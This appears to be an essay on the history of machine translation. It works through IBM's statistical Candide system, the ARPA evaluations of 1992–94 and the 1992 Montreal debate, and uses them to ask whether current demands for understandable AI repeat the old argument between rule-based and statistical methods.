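# Do calls for understandable AI repeat the debate over rule-based and statistical translation?

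## How translation programs work and what understanding one means

Machine translation is the use of computers to translate text from one human language into another. Warren Weaver, an American mathematician and science administrator, proposed it in a 1949 memorandum, and research groups soon formed in the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. For decades, most of their programs consisted of dictionaries and grammar rules that people had written and could read. In the late 1980s, a group at IBM built a translation program based on probabilities, and researchers argued for some years over whether anyone could test, repair or trust a program that nobody could understand by reading its rules. Statistical programs eventually replaced rule-based ones, and neural networks later replaced both. Today many people ask that artificial intelligence in general be understandable before anyone relies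 on it. Whether this repeats the earlier debate depends on what translation programs do and what it means to understand one.

### One sentence, three kinds of program

The French sentence *Londres plaît à Sam* means "Sam likes London". Translated word for word, it becomes "London pleases to Sam", because the thing liked is the subject of the French verb but the object of the English one.

Rule-based translation works by dictionaries and grammar rules that people write. The textbook chapter *Machine Translation Engines* (1994) uses the same pair of sentences, in the other direction, to show the usual three stages. The first is analysis. The program looks up each word, and a rule of French inflection leads it from *plaît* to the dictionary form *plaire*. A parser with a French grammar then builds a small tree in which *plaire* is the head, *Londres* the subject and *Sam* the object. Next comes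 transfer, which turns the French tree into an English one. Dictionary rules replace *Londres* with *London*, but the verb needs a rule of its own:

*plaire* (subject Y, object X) ↔ *like* (subject X, object Y)

X and Y stand for whatever phrases fill those places, so Sam moves from object to subject. In the last stage, generation, the program uses an English grammar to put the subject first and add *-s* to the verb, which produces "Sam likes London".

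Somebody has to write such a rule for every verb that behaves like *plaire*, and make sure that the ordinary rule (subjects translate as subjects) does not apply to those verbs. Real systems were much more complex. Pigott (1987) listed ten main steps in Systran, a rule-based system then in use at the European Commission, with separate routines for distinguishing words that look alike and for finding where clauses begin and end.

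Deeper analysis would make the special rule for *plaire* unnecessary. If the program labels Sam as the one who has the experience and London as what the experience is about, the French and English trees have the same roles, and the program does not need to swap Sam and London. Taken to its limit, such analysis produces an interlingua, a representation of meaning that is independent of any one language. The system generates the translation directly from the interlingua, without a transfer step. This design needs far fewer components when there are many languages. A transfer system for *n* languages needs *n*(*n* − 1) transfer components, which is 20 for five languages and 72 for nine, while an interlingual system needs only an analyser and a generator for each language.

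The difficulty is choosing the interlingua's vocabulary. Spanish has one word for an inside corner (*rincón*) and another for an outside corner (*esquina*), so a designer must either take English as basic and have one concept, or have two and make every English *corner* ambiguous. Japanese has different words for older and younger brothers. If an interlingua served Japanese as well as French and English, the program would have to decide whether Sam's brother is older than Sam even when translating from English into French, where neither language requires the distinction. Hutchins (1984) made the same point with *know*, which French splits into *connaître* and *savoir*. A transfer system has to make that choice only when the target is French, but an interlingual system has to make it whatever the target. In 1994 interlinguas were still more popular in research than in commercial development.

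Statistical translation uses probabilities instead of a rule for *plaire*. It estimates them from a parallel corpus, a collection of texts paired sentence by sentence with their translations. Weaver had suggested treating a foreign text as English in code, and a statistical program does roughly this. It scores a possible English sentence by multiplying the probability of the French given that English by the probability of the English itself, and it searches for the sentence with the highest score. Lee's *I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that* explains the same calculation for speech recognition, where a sound recording takes the place of the French.

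Three candidate translations show how the two factors work. "London pleases to Sam" matches the French well word by word, but the second factor gives it a low score because English texts hardly ever contain "pleases to". "Sam likes London" and "London likes Sam" contain the same words. If the first factor scored only word pairs, they would tie on it and the second factor would decide. It would favour the right answer, "Sam likes London", only because English texts more often describe people liking cities than the reverse. A better model of word order might help, or might make things worse, since the French has London first. Critics described this as translating with no knowledge of language. Although such a system had no explicit grammar, Hirst replies in *Computational Linguistics*, a history of the field, that it had plenty of knowledge, in the form of correspondences between French and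 English and their probabilities.

In neural translation, a trained network does the whole job. The network is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) explains that nearly all current language models use a design called the Transformer, and that the most common kind learns by predicting the next word of a text. Given the French sentence and a request for English, such a model turns each word into a list of numbers and recalculates those lists through many layers, so that the numbers for *plaît* come to depend on the words around it. It then produces a probability for each possible next word. If *Sam* gets the highest, the program adds *Sam* to the text and runs the network again, which gives *likes*, and then *London*. No line of the program swaps the subject and object. If something in the network does,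 it is somewhere among the weights, and a researcher has to look for it there.

Rule-based systems led research from the 1950s to the end of the 1980s, with a long gap in American funding after a damning official report in 1966. In *The history of machine translation in a nutshell*, Hutchins (2014) dates the turn to statistical translation to IBM's experiments at the end of the 1980s and describes it as the dominant framework after 2000. His history does not cover neural translation, which became the leading approach around 2016.

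### What it means to understand a program

People who say they understand a system, or that nobody does, may be judging it by any of four standards: whether a person can read its parts, whether someone can say which parts produced a given output and why, whether a theory explains why the method works at all, or whether outsiders can follow it as well as specialists. A system can meet some of these standards but not others.

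A translation program can be made of readable rules and still produce output that is hard to trace. Johnson, Krauwer and colleagues described this problem in *Controlling Complex Systems of Linguistic Rules* in 1983, when they were designing Eurotra, the European Community's rule-based project to translate among all its official languages. The kind of rule they discuss is simple to read and tells the program to build one structure when it finds another. But they found that as a collection of such rules grows, rules that are supposed to be independent begin to interact in unforeseen ways. Rule writers then add tests and flags to keep rules from applying where they should not, and the flags have "no meaning for anyone but the user responsible". A newcomer could read any rule and still not know why a sentence was translated as it was. The Eurotra designers proposed a filter at the entrance and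 exit of each module, partly to make errors easier to trace.

A program's output can be traceable without a theory behind it. One example is a cheap German–English program that *Machine Translation Engines* tried on a bulletin of travel news. (The chapter calls this older design, which replaces words and then roughly reorders them, a "transformer" engine; it is unrelated to the neural network of that name.) The bulletin reported that, according to the ADAC, the German motoring club, bathers on the Côte d'Azur should expect patches of tar and oil. The program produced "is to be calculated loudly ADAC isolated with pollutions". A reader with a German dictionary can trace the mistakes without seeing any of the program's rules. *Laut* means "according to" but also "loud", and *rechnen* means "calculate" but, with *mit*, "expect". But there is no reason to expect good English from such a method,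 because the engine has no English grammar and its output is grammatical when the structures of the two languages happen to match.

Statistical translation is nearly the reverse. By a standard result in probability theory, if both its estimates were exact, picking the sentence with the highest product would be wrong less often than any other way of picking. This explains well why the method should work, but does very little to explain why one particular sentence came out as "London likes Sam". That happened because one product of many small numbers was slightly larger than another. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, an essay on what researchers mean by "interpretability", gives a purer example. For linear models, which add up weighted features, one can prove that training arrives at a single solution. The proof holds even if the features are too many or too obscure for anyone to read,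 but modern deep learning has no such proof.

Finally, outsiders can follow an explanation that reveals nothing about the mechanism. The same essay mentions diagnostic models that support a verdict by pointing to similar cases, for example by comparing a tumour to others that were malignant. A patient can grasp this at once, but it doesn't show what the model's parts do or the steps of its computation. Whether it counts as understanding depends on whether the resemblance influenced the verdict.

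A neural network is perfectly traceable in one respect, since anyone with the weights can write down every multiplication that led to *likes*. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) use this in *What is Interpretability?* to argue that complexity never takes an explanation away and only makes it harder to understand, just as a deduction with a million premises is still valid. This seems right, but it leaves the problem of understanding the explanation, and people who ask for understandable AI want a trace that a person can take in. By that standard, size counts against readable systems too, and *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* accepts that an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

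Interpretability research tries to make the workings of AI models understandable to people. It may aim at any of the four kinds of understanding, and its papers often do not make clear which. Some researchers build models that are interpretable by design, which people can read from the start. The company FICO, for instance, trains its credit-scoring models with logistic regression, a simple method that gives each feature a weight, and cites interpretability as a reason. Other researchers explain a model after it has been trained, for example by having a second model describe the first one's choices in words. This keeps the original model's accuracy intact, but the explanation may describe a process that never took place.

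### Trust, and two versions of the claim

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) gives the definition of trust used here. A person trusts a model to do a particular task if they believe it can do the task and accept being vulnerable to the result. Someone who knows both languages and checks every line is therefore not trusting the translation program. Trust in a program for one task also need not extend to another, so a traveller may reasonably rely on it for menus but not for contracts.

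Such trust is warranted if the model's actual capability causes it. Jacovi and Miller's test is to change the capability and see whether the trust changes with it. Suppose that people trust a translation site because its pages look professional. If the site secretly switched to a worse translator but kept the same pages, they would go on trusting it, so their trust was unwarranted even while the translations were good.

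Trust can be warranted in two ways. A doctor may earn it by citing respectable studies for a diagnosis or by having a long record of correct diagnoses. With models, the first way requires the user to understand how the model actually reasons and to find that it reasons as it should. This is demanding, because a layman may follow every branch of a small decision tree on a specialist subject and have no idea whether the branches are sensible. The second way relies on evidence about the model's behaviour, such as test sets, results in actual use, or an expert's opinion. Here the user in effect trusts the evaluation, which is useful only if the test cases resemble the ones that matter later.

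The claim has a strong and a weak form. The strong form is that trust in a system is unwarranted if nobody understands it, however good its record. A committee of the House of Lords came close to this in 2018. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *To Lead in AI, House of Lords Urges UK to stay nimble*, a law firm's summary, the committee held it unacceptable to deploy a system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions, even if this requirement made it somewhat less accurate. The rule covers only deployment in serious cases, but under it a good record cannot make up for a missing explanation.

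The weak form is that understanding is one of several sources of justification. Jacovi and Miller's two routes are a version of this view. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, moves further from the strong form and defends "computational reliabilism", the view that an algorithm's reliability can justify belief in its results without anyone seeing inside it.

The strong claim runs into difficulty over who must understand the program, and in what sense. If users must understand it, hardly anyone is justified in trusting any translation program, even a rule-based one. If a specialist's understanding is enough, users are relying on an expert's word, which is a different justification from understanding.

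Still, the worry behind it is real, and *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes the best-known example. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma, presumably because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. The prediction was correct for the hospitals' records, and a test on more of those records would have confirmed it. But if hospitals had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it could have given asthmatics low priority. Someone who read the model could notice this problem before it harmed any patient. Someone who tested it on the right cases could also notice, but they would first have had to think of checking asthma.

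## IBM's Candide and its tests against rule-based systems

From the late 1980s, IBM's researchers built Candide, an experimental program to translate French into English. They started with almost no grammar and estimated the program's probabilities mostly from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which the law requires in both languages. Between 1992 and 1994, an American government agency tested Candide alongside commercial systems, including Systran. The tests compared a program that nobody could understand by reading its rules with programs whose rules people had written.

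### The formula

Call the French sentence *f* and a possible English translation *e*. The program should choose the *e* with the highest P(*e*|*f*), the probability of the English given the French. Bayes' theorem, which relates a conditional probability to its reverse, gives

P(*e*|*f*) = P(*f*|*e*) × P(*e*) / P(*f*)

The French sentence is the same for every candidate, so P(*f*) doesn't affect the choice and drops out. The remaining rule is to choose the *e* that maximises P(*f*|*e*) × P(*e*). *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1993) called this the fundamental equation of machine translation.

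These two factors scored the translations of *Londres plaît à Sam*. IBM called the first the translation model, and its score is high when the English has the right words in roughly the right places. IBM called the second the language model, and its score is high when the English is good, regardless of the French.

Candide translated into English, but its translation model estimated the probability of the French sentence given the English. The advantage is that the translation model can be a poor model of French. IBM's models gave most of their probability to strings of words that no French speaker would produce, but this did little harm, because the program only had to score the French sentence it was translating, not write one. If the group had estimated P(*e*|*f*) directly with an equally crude model, most of the probability would have gone to bad English, and no second factor would have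 corrected this.

Candide's language model was mainly a trigram model, which gives each word a probability based on the two words before it. In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990) tested how well such a model can recover word order. They scrambled 38 English sentences of at most ten words and had a program look for the most probable order. It restored 24 sentences exactly and found another order with the same meaning for eight more. One of the six failures turned "In our organization research has two missions" into "In our missions research organization has two", which is nonsense as a whole even though any three neighbouring words in it are passable English.

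Brown and colleagues wrote in 1993 that the equation was "fanciful at best" as an account of how a human translates. They thought it enough that the equation was formally correct, and saw the real question as whether anyone could estimate its two factors well enough to get acceptable translations.

### A training run on two sentence pairs

A parallel corpus pairs sentences with their translations but does not record which word translates which. Researchers could calculate the translation probabilities by counting if they knew the links between words, and they could work out the likely links if they knew the probabilities. IBM used a standard method, the EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm, which starts from a guess at the probabilities, uses them to estimate the links, uses those links to improve the probabilities, and then repeats the process.

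Model 1, the simplest of IBM's models, ignores word order and relies on t(*f*|*e*), the probability that an English word *e* translates to a French word *f*. The full version also adds an invisible "null" word to each English sentence to account for French words with no English counterpart, but the example here omits it.

Suppose that the whole corpus consists of two pairs, *la maison* / "the house" and *maison* / "house". At the start, both French words are equally likely translations of each English word, so all four probabilities are 0.50. In the first pair, *maison* could come from "the" or from "house", and the program divides it between them in proportion to their current probabilities. The share that goes to "house" is

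t(*maison*|house) / [t(*maison*|the) + t(*maison*|house)] = 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.50) = 0.50

In the second pair, *maison* can come only from "house", so "house" gets a full count of 1. Adding the half count from the first pair gives "house" 1.5 counts for *maison*. It also has half a count for *la*, for a total of 2, so the new probability that "house" yields *maison* is 1.5/2 = 0.75.

In the second round, "house" gets a larger share of *maison* in the first pair, 0.75/(0.50 + 0.75) = 0.60, and a smaller share of *la*, 0.25/(0.50 + 0.25) = 0.33. Adding the full count of 1 from the second pair gives totals of 1.60 for *maison* and 0.33 for *la*. The probability that "house" is translated as *maison* is now 1.60/1.93, or about 0.83.

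| Round | house → *maison* | house → *la* | the → *la* | the → *maison* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.828 | 0.172 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.886 | 0.114 | 0.715 | 0.285 |

The second pair contains neither "the" nor *la*, but it helps match them because as more of *maison* is assigned to "house", *la* makes up more of what remains for "the". With further rounds, both probabilities approach 1. Brown and colleagues describe the same effect with *La porte est rouge* and "The door is red". Once "red" accounts for *rouge*, the count for *porte* as a translation of "red" dwindles.

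Model 1 reaches the same result from any starting values that contain no zeros, so IBM used it to supply starting values for four more realistic models. Model 2 adds probabilities for the positions of words. Model 3 adds "fertility", the number of French words that an English word produces, since "not" usually becomes both *ne* and *pas*. Model 4 makes it easier for the words of a phrase to move together, and sorts words into about 50 classes so that an adjective can come before its noun in English and after it in French. Model 5 stops assigning probability to impossible arrangements, such as two words in the same position.

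### What a person could read in the numbers

Every number in the toy run has a meaning one can put into words, and the same was true at full size. For the 1993 paper, IBM began with 2,437,020,096 word-pair probabilities, all equal. After 12 rounds of training on 1,778,620 sentence pairs, 1,658,364 probabilities were still large enough to keep, an average of about 39 French words for each English word. Anyone who knew both languages could look up a word in this table and judge its entries. For "farmers", the table lists *agriculteurs* with probability 0.442 and *les* with 0.418, because French often uses an article where English has none.

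In the 1990 experiments, the table gave the English word "hear" a 0.992 probability of being translated as *bravo* and only 0.005 as *entendre*, the ordinary French verb for hearing. This happened because English-speaking members of the Canadian parliament show approval by shouting "Hear, hear!" and French-speaking ones shout *Bravo!* The probabilities were right for the parliament's records, but a person who read them could have foreseen trouble with ordinary sentences about hearing something, much as a reader of the pneumonia model could notice the entry for asthma.

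It was much harder to explain why Candide translated a particular sentence as it did. In *The Candide System for Machine Translation*, Berger, Brown and colleagues described a 1994 version whose parameters IBM had fitted to 2,205,733 sentence pairs, using about 3,600 hours of processor time. The words of a single pair of sentences, the question "What is the anticipated cost of administering and collecting fees under the new proposal?" and its French translation, can be aligned in 1.9 × 10²⁵ ways.

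The group could sort Candide's errors into those where the search had missed the sentence with the highest product and those where that sentence was itself a bad translation. Only 5% were search errors. The others occurred because the wrong sentence had a higher product than the right one. A researcher could compare the two products factor by factor to see where the wrong sentence had gained. But this would not show what to change, because each factor is a compromise among many sentence pairs, and changing it to fix one translation may spoil others.

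Brown and colleagues admitted a similar difficulty in their own models. In Models 1 and 2, the number of French words that "the" produces depends partly on the position probabilities, but the effect of adjusting any one of these was "not immediately clear". In Model 3 they gave this number, which they called fertility, its own probabilities, which a person can read directly.

The IBM researchers could trace some mistakes. When they paired *Il me semble faire signe que oui* with "It seems to me that he is nodding", Model 1 correctly linked *Il* to "he", but the later models wrongly linked it to "It". The position probabilities caused the error by making a link between distant words unlikely. Knowing the cause did not let the researchers fix it, because they had no model linguistically sophisticated enough to make the link properly.

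People who wrote rules had similar trouble with repairs. In *A critique of Statistical Machine Translation* (2009), Way reports Makoto Nagao's recollection of why he proposed, in the early 1980s, that programs translate by analogy with stored examples. One reason was that nobody could be confident which grammar rules to change, or how, to make a rule-based system handle a particular expression. Nagao was promoting a rival method, but the designers of Eurotra, a rule-based project, had made much the same complaint.

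By the time of Way's article, statistical systems dominated research and used groups of words rather than single words as their units. Way grants that it is "absolutely clear" why such a system outputs one translation and not another, since the output has the highest score. But he finds no account of how the system deals with any given construction. He writes that most statistical researchers could not say whether their systems coped with the hard cases that linguists had catalogued, and that those who could would find it difficult to say how. One of his examples is a change of grammatical relations, as between *plaire* and "like". A rule-writer could point to the rule for *plaire*, but a statistical researcher could point only to the formula. Such cases are not rare. In one corpus Way cites, 10.5% of the Spanish sentences and 12.4% of the Arabic ones differed structurally from English in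 at least one of these ways.

His complaint needs some qualification, because he explains one recurring error himself. Statistical systems of the time tended to leave out verbs, producing, for example, "The two sides on the role of the World Trade Organization" where a human translator had "The two sides highlighted the role". A verb has many forms, so each appears only a few times in the language model's training data, and a string without the verb may score higher. This explains the type of error well, but he could work it out from the method in general, without looking up which numbers produced that sentence.

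Way also criticizes the research as hard to follow. He reports that most translators, and many people with long experience in machine translation, found the basic statistical model extremely difficult to understand. He gives no survey, and he had worked on example-based translation, which the statistical methods had overshadowed. But IBM's writing clearly changed. The 1990 paper explained its model by working through an example, while the 1993 paper was written for readers comfortable with Lagrange multipliers and partial differentiation. Peter Brown, the first author of both, told Way that his group had no background in linguistics and wrote in the language of statistics.

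This was a failure by the fourth standard, whether outsiders can follow the system, and better writing could have fixed part of it. Way and a colleague suggest another cause. A rule-based system builds its translation in steps that look sensible to a person, while a statistical system proposes thousands of candidates and picks the most probable. Readers who look for a plausible account of translating in the statistical method will not find one, and looking for it makes the method harder to understand.

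### The reception in 1988

The group first presented its work to other translation researchers at a conference in Pittsburgh on 12–14 June 1988, in *A statistical approach to French/English translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1988). It sent a nearly identical paper, *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1988), to COLING, a leading computational linguistics conference, which met in Budapest that August. The COLING paper was cautious. The project was less than a year old and had not yet translated anything. The paper contained lists of word translations with their probabilities and an early form of the word-order experiment. The group called the paper "somewhat speculative", said they were keeping an open mind about grammar, and asked for cooperation.

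In a review that Way prints, one of COLING's reviewers wrote that Weaver had already proposed the statistical approach in 1949 and that everyone had recognised it as mistaken by 1950. The reviewer added that "the crude force of computers is not science" and that the paper was beyond the scope of the conference. Way checked this history and found that researchers had immediately rejected Weaver's idea of treating translation as code-breaking. Their rejection of that idea gave little reason to oppose using probability. The organisers accepted the paper anyway, and Brown still had the review on his office wall some twenty years later.

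In Pittsburgh, Brown spoke on a panel about rival approaches to machine translation. Way asked several people who were there what they remembered. Pierre Isabelle recalled people shaking their heads and grunting in disbelief. He also remembered Brown saying that statistics was about to eradicate rule-based translation research, as it had rule-based speech research, though he was not certain that Brown had said it on that occasion. Isabelle said the discussion afterwards was a mess because nobody had understood the talk well enough to raise a technical objection. Harold Somers, who sat next to Brown, thought someone had probably asked where the linguistic intuition was, and that the answer would have been that there wasn't any. Walter Daelemans remembered members of the Eurotra team from Leuven laughing the talk off as word-by-word translation again, which he thought was probably fair at the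 time.

Brown remembered it differently. He told Way that he liked to provoke but would not have talked about eradicating anyone's research, and that colleagues who had been there agreed. He had wanted to show that the mathematics was right and to see how far he could get with minimal linguistics, so that others would add more.

These memories date from two decades later and conflict on the most quotable point, but they agree that the audience was hostile and that the objections concerned the kind of work being presented. The objections could hardly have concerned translation quality, since there were no translations to judge. The COLING paper conceded that the "many weighty objections" could be answered only by building a machine that translated satisfactorily.

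### From 73 sentences to the ARPA tests

For the first translations, reported in the 1990 paper, the group limited the English vocabulary to 1,000 common words and the French to 1,700, and had the program translate 73 new sentences from the parliamentary record. They judged the results themselves and counted 35, or 48%, as reasonable translations. Another 27 were ungrammatical, such as "You need of the whole benefits available" for a sentence meaning "You need all the help you can get".

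A harder test came from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense. ARPA supported Candide and two other translation projects, which used very different methods and translated from different languages. White, O'Connell and Carlson explain in *Evaluation of Machine Translation* that ARPA therefore wanted a "black-box" evaluation, which judges only a system's output. Commercial systems took part for comparison. Systran, which some people considered the best in the world, was the benchmark for French.

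The first round, in July 1992, used two methods that ARPA soon gave up. In one, professionals translated American newspaper articles into French, Spanish and Japanese, the systems translated them back into English, and readers answered multiple-choice questions about the results. All the systems worked from the same articles, but a poor result might be the fault of the human translator. In the other, panels of three professional translators graded the output. They needed about 26 minutes per passage. White, O'Connell and O'Mara add in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* that it was hard to recruit enough experts for a week or more and harder to get them to agree.

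The replacement needed no one who knew French. *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program*, by White and O'Connell, describes the 1993 version, in which each system translated 22 texts from its source language, eight of them general news and 14 about company mergers and acquisitions. The French texts were 300 to 500 words long. Eleven native speakers of English rated the translations. For fluency, they marked each sentence from one to five for how well formed it was. For adequacy, they compared the machine's translation with an expert's, which the organisers had divided into fragments of about 11 words. They marked from one to five how much of each fragment's meaning appeared in the machine's version. The fragment size was a compromise, because longer fragments might have favoured systems built on grammar and shorter ones statistical systems.

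The organisers also applied the new marks to output from 1992, so there are scores for two years. They divided each average mark by five, which makes the lowest possible score 0.2.

| | Fluency 1992 | Fluency 1993 | Adequacy 1992 | Adequacy 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systran | .466 | .540 | .686 | .743 |
| Candide | .511 | .580 | .575 | .670 |

Candide's English read better than Systran's in both years but conveyed less of the meaning. Its lead in fluency was small, about a fifth of a point on the five-point scale in 1993, and its deficit in adequacy was nearly twice that. This pattern fits the formula, in which one factor is higher for good English regardless of the French. The difference in material may also have contributed, since Candide had trained mostly on parliamentary debates and was tested on news. The combination is awkward for users because fluent English can hide a loss of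 meaning from anyone who does not read French.

The comprehension test continued with texts originally written in French. In 1993, readers of Systran's translations answered 81.3% of the questions correctly, and readers of Candide's answered 72.9%. All the comprehension scores that White and O'Connell report are multiples of 1/48, which suggests that there were only 48 questions and that the two systems were four answers apart.

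ARPA widened the field in January 1994. As White and colleagues report, 13 commercial or institutional systems took part across the three languages, and 30 raters judged translations of 20 passages from each language. XLT, a commercial system, had the highest French–English scores on all three measures:

| January 1994 | Adequacy | Fluency | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLT | .786 | .554 | .851 |
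| Candide | .638 | .524 | .781 |

Candide's fluency and adequacy had both improved since 1993. Its fluency score appeared to fall from .580 to .524 because the organisers had changed the scale so that the lowest mark counted as 0. On the new scale, its 1993 scores would have been about .475 for fluency and .588 for adequacy. Candide was also now ahead of Systran on comprehension, where Systran had the lowest French score at .684. The gap between them was about a dozen answers out of 120, with six questions on each of 20 passages.

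These results would not have settled the 1988 argument in IBM's favour, because a commercial system conveyed meaning better in every round. But they made it hard to keep claiming that the statistical approach was a mistake everyone had recognised by 1950. After about five years of work, a program with hardly any hand-written grammar at its core was competing with mature products on texts of a kind it had mostly not trained on. The raters could establish this without knowing how any of the systems worked.

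Candide also did well as an aid to human translators. IBM's tool Transman showed the user the French text, Candide's translation and a dictionary side by side. In 1993, novice translators took about 63% as long with it as without it, and their work scored about the same. Because they were checking and correcting the output, they did not have to trust the program in the sense defined earlier. ARPA later dropped such comparisons because the results depended so much on the translator's skill and on the convenience of the tool.

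IBM also ran its own test each year. Candide translated 100 new sentences of 15 words or fewer from the parliamentary record, and IBM judged each translation correct or incorrect. The 1992 system got 45 right and the 1993 system got 62. This test was easier than ARPA's because the sentences were short and of the kind Candide had trained on.

By then Candide was no longer purely statistical. The early models had to learn separately that "speaks" goes with *parle* and "speak" with *parlent*, as if the words were unrelated. So the group added a stage of analysis before the statistical translation and a stage of synthesis after it, the same three-part arrangement used in rule-based transfer systems. Berger and colleagues report that in the first stage the program corrected spelling, divided the French into shorter phrases and took out names and numbers, which it translated by rule. It reduced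 verbs to their infinitives with a marker for the tense. It also rearranged both languages to make them more alike, so that "my aunt's pen" became something close to "the pen of my aunt", matching the order of *le stylo de ma tante*. The group had also added a language model for the final choice among candidate translations, based on a grammar that could connect distant words.

The critic Yorick Wilks charged IBM with borrowing from linguistics, and this list helps explain why. The group could reply that it had planned to do so from the start. In the 1990 paper, it announced work on word forms and hoped for grammars of both languages, and in 1993 Brown and colleagues wrote that they intended neither to ignore linguistics nor to replace it. The borrowing does complicate the test results, because ARPA compared whole systems. Its scores don't show how much of Candide's improvement came from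 better statistics and how much from rules that a person could read.

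## The 1992 debate on whether a translator must be understood

Wilks made that charge in Montreal in June 1992, at a conference on the methods of machine translation. The organisers, Pierre Isabelle and Elliot Macklovitch, gave it the theme "Empiricist versus Rationalist Methods". The rationalists built translation programs from hand-written rules, and the empiricists built them from large collections of existing translations. These meanings were narrower than the ones in philosophy, where empiricists hold that knowledge comes from experience and rationalists hold that some of it is innate or comes from reasoning.

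Robert Mercer spoke for IBM's group in a talk titled "Rationalist MT: another cargo cult or just plain snake oil?" (Mitchell, *Whether Something Works*). According to Whitecomb's *Statistical Methods Gaining Ground* (1992), Mercer predicted that rationalist methods would be "on the scrapheap five years from now". His evidence was speech recognition, where results had improved dramatically after researchers replaced rules about sounds with probabilities. Jaime Carbonell of Carnegie Mellon University objected that speech recognition was hardly a success. Mercer answered that it was an incredible success compared with the rationalist kind. Martin Kay of Xerox added that in written text, words that are far apart can depend on each other, which had apparently not mattered for speech. Whitecomb thought none of this was a defence of rules, and was surprised at how easily the rationalists seemed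 to accept defeat.

Wilks was the invited speaker for the other side, and published his talk as *Stone Soup and the French Room* (Wilks, 1994). In the folk tale, a traveller claims to make soup from a stone and then borrows everything that gives it flavour. Wilks compared IBM's statistics to the stone, and thought the program's progress now came from the word tables and grammar the group had borrowed. The "French Room" refers to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following instructions for handling the symbols. Wilks said IBM's group gloried in not even needing French speakers.

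He championed Systran reluctantly, telling his own side that they would have to accept it as their representative, "like it or not", because it was the rule-based system that could still beat IBM's. Many on that side had spent years on more ambitious projects such as Eurotra.

### A debate in which the speakers swapped sides

The conference closed with a mock "medieval disputation". The organisers encouraged heckling and gave the moderator, Margaret King, a referee's whistle. They had asked the speakers to defend approaches they did not practise, so Kenneth Church, who worked on statistical methods at AT&T, spoke for rationalism, as did Geoffrey Sampson. Graeme Hirst and Ron Kaplan spoke for empiricism. Their speeches are therefore poor evidence of what they believed, but they do show what well-informed opponents considered a good, or at least entertaining, case for the other side.

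Mitchell transcribed an audio recording of the event. Church said the statisticians were offering a free lunch, but that this did not make it any good: "If you want answers requiring thought, you have to pay." Sampson asked why anyone would feed parliamentary records to a program in the hope that it would discover that *marquées d'un astérisque* goes with "starred", when people already knew this. Kaplan complained that rule-based programs produced "catastrophes" when given the variety of real text, whereas a good program would get worse gradually. Hirst called linguists' intuitions unreliable, but he also made fun of IBM, and proposed that people who want to build a translation program should study translators instead of translations.

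Steve Richardson, a researcher at Microsoft, objected to how Whitecomb equated "rationalist" with rule-based and "empiricist" with data-driven, in a letter that Language Industry Monitor printed as *TMI ’92* (1992). Participants had acknowledged in open discussion that this was misleading. Richardson wrote that many people had reasoned at length about how to apply statistics to translation, and that many had built rule-based systems by examining a good deal of data.

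The history of Systran supports his point. Pigott (1993), in *Systran Development at the EC Commission 1976 to 1992*, describes how he and his colleagues improved the system for the European Commission. Its inventor, Peter Toma, had not based it on any linguistic theory, and the developers worked largely by trial and error on real texts. For example, grammar books mostly describe the colon as a mark that introduces something within a sentence. In the Commission's texts, it far more often marked the end of a sentence, and the translations improved considerably once the developers changed the program's default. They wrote the new rule by hand, but they chose it because of how often colons ended sentences in those texts.

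Wilks also thought the opposition between the two philosophies "silly", since everyone working on translation has to care about success. The labels describe where a program's knowledge comes from, not whether people must be able to understand the program. Five of the arguments made in Montreal or in the published papers bear on that second question.

### Judging a program that nobody comprehends

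After the speeches, Hirst asked Kaplan, who was on his own side in the debate, how anyone could tell that an immensely complicated structure had succeeded without being able to comprehend it. Spelled out, the argument behind the question is this:

1. To judge whether a program has succeeded, one must comprehend what is inside it.
2. Nobody can comprehend what is inside a large data-driven program.
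3. So nobody can judge whether such a program has succeeded.

Kaplan denied the first premise. He called the demand to chart everything on the inside "crazy" because nobody would ever manage it. He said, "It's not a hard problem, it's an empirical question," which should be answered by comparing how the program behaves with how people behave.

Kaplan was right on the main point, and Wilks agreed with him. Wilks advised IBM's critics not to ask for special tests just because they disliked the results of the usual ones, and ARPA's evaluators were about to compare Candide with Systran without examining how either worked. But Kaplan was wrong to say that the problem was not hard. Kay, who summed up the debate, said that the empiricists would have to consider a wider range of facts, including how people interpret and react to a translation and when it is appropriate.

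People also translate the same sentence differently. In *In Defense of Rationalist Approaches to MT Research*, Farwell gave bilingual people a news report about AT&T's attempt to buy the company NCR and asked them to translate its last sentence, "NCR said it had not decided whether its board would meet before then." He prints a sample of 11 translations into Spanish, German, Chinese and Japanese. Ten include the equivalent of "directors", which the English sentence leaves out, and six add a word for "yet". Most avoid saying who had not decided, but one Chinese version has "they", as if the translator had pictured a group of people. Any of these versions would be acceptable from a program, but a judge who compared it with only one of the others might mark it down.

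Farwell used the example differently, to defend the rationalist method. His premises are that a text has many possible interpretations, that each interpretation has many good translations, and that the right choice depends on circumstances outside the text. Researchers can study this dependence by stating explicit hypotheses about it and testing them on translations collected for the purpose. He concluded that the rationalist method is a reasonable way to develop translation programs.

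He deliberately claimed no more than that. A stronger defence would have shown that data-driven methods could never cope with so much variation, but Farwell thought this impossible to show. If there is a rationalist account of every variant, he reasoned, there must be some empiricist account as well. This concession gives away most of what the rationalists in Montreal needed, but it seems correct, since a regularity that a researcher can describe is one that a program might learn from enough examples. (Comprehension was no guarantee of accuracy either. Farwell's own paraphrase of the sentence gives the date as 5 May, while the news report has 1 May.)

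His remaining defence is that researchers can learn from some failed hypotheses what to work on next, and perhaps how to solve it, but learn nothing from others. This difference matters most to people who have to correct a program's mistakes.

### Repairing errors

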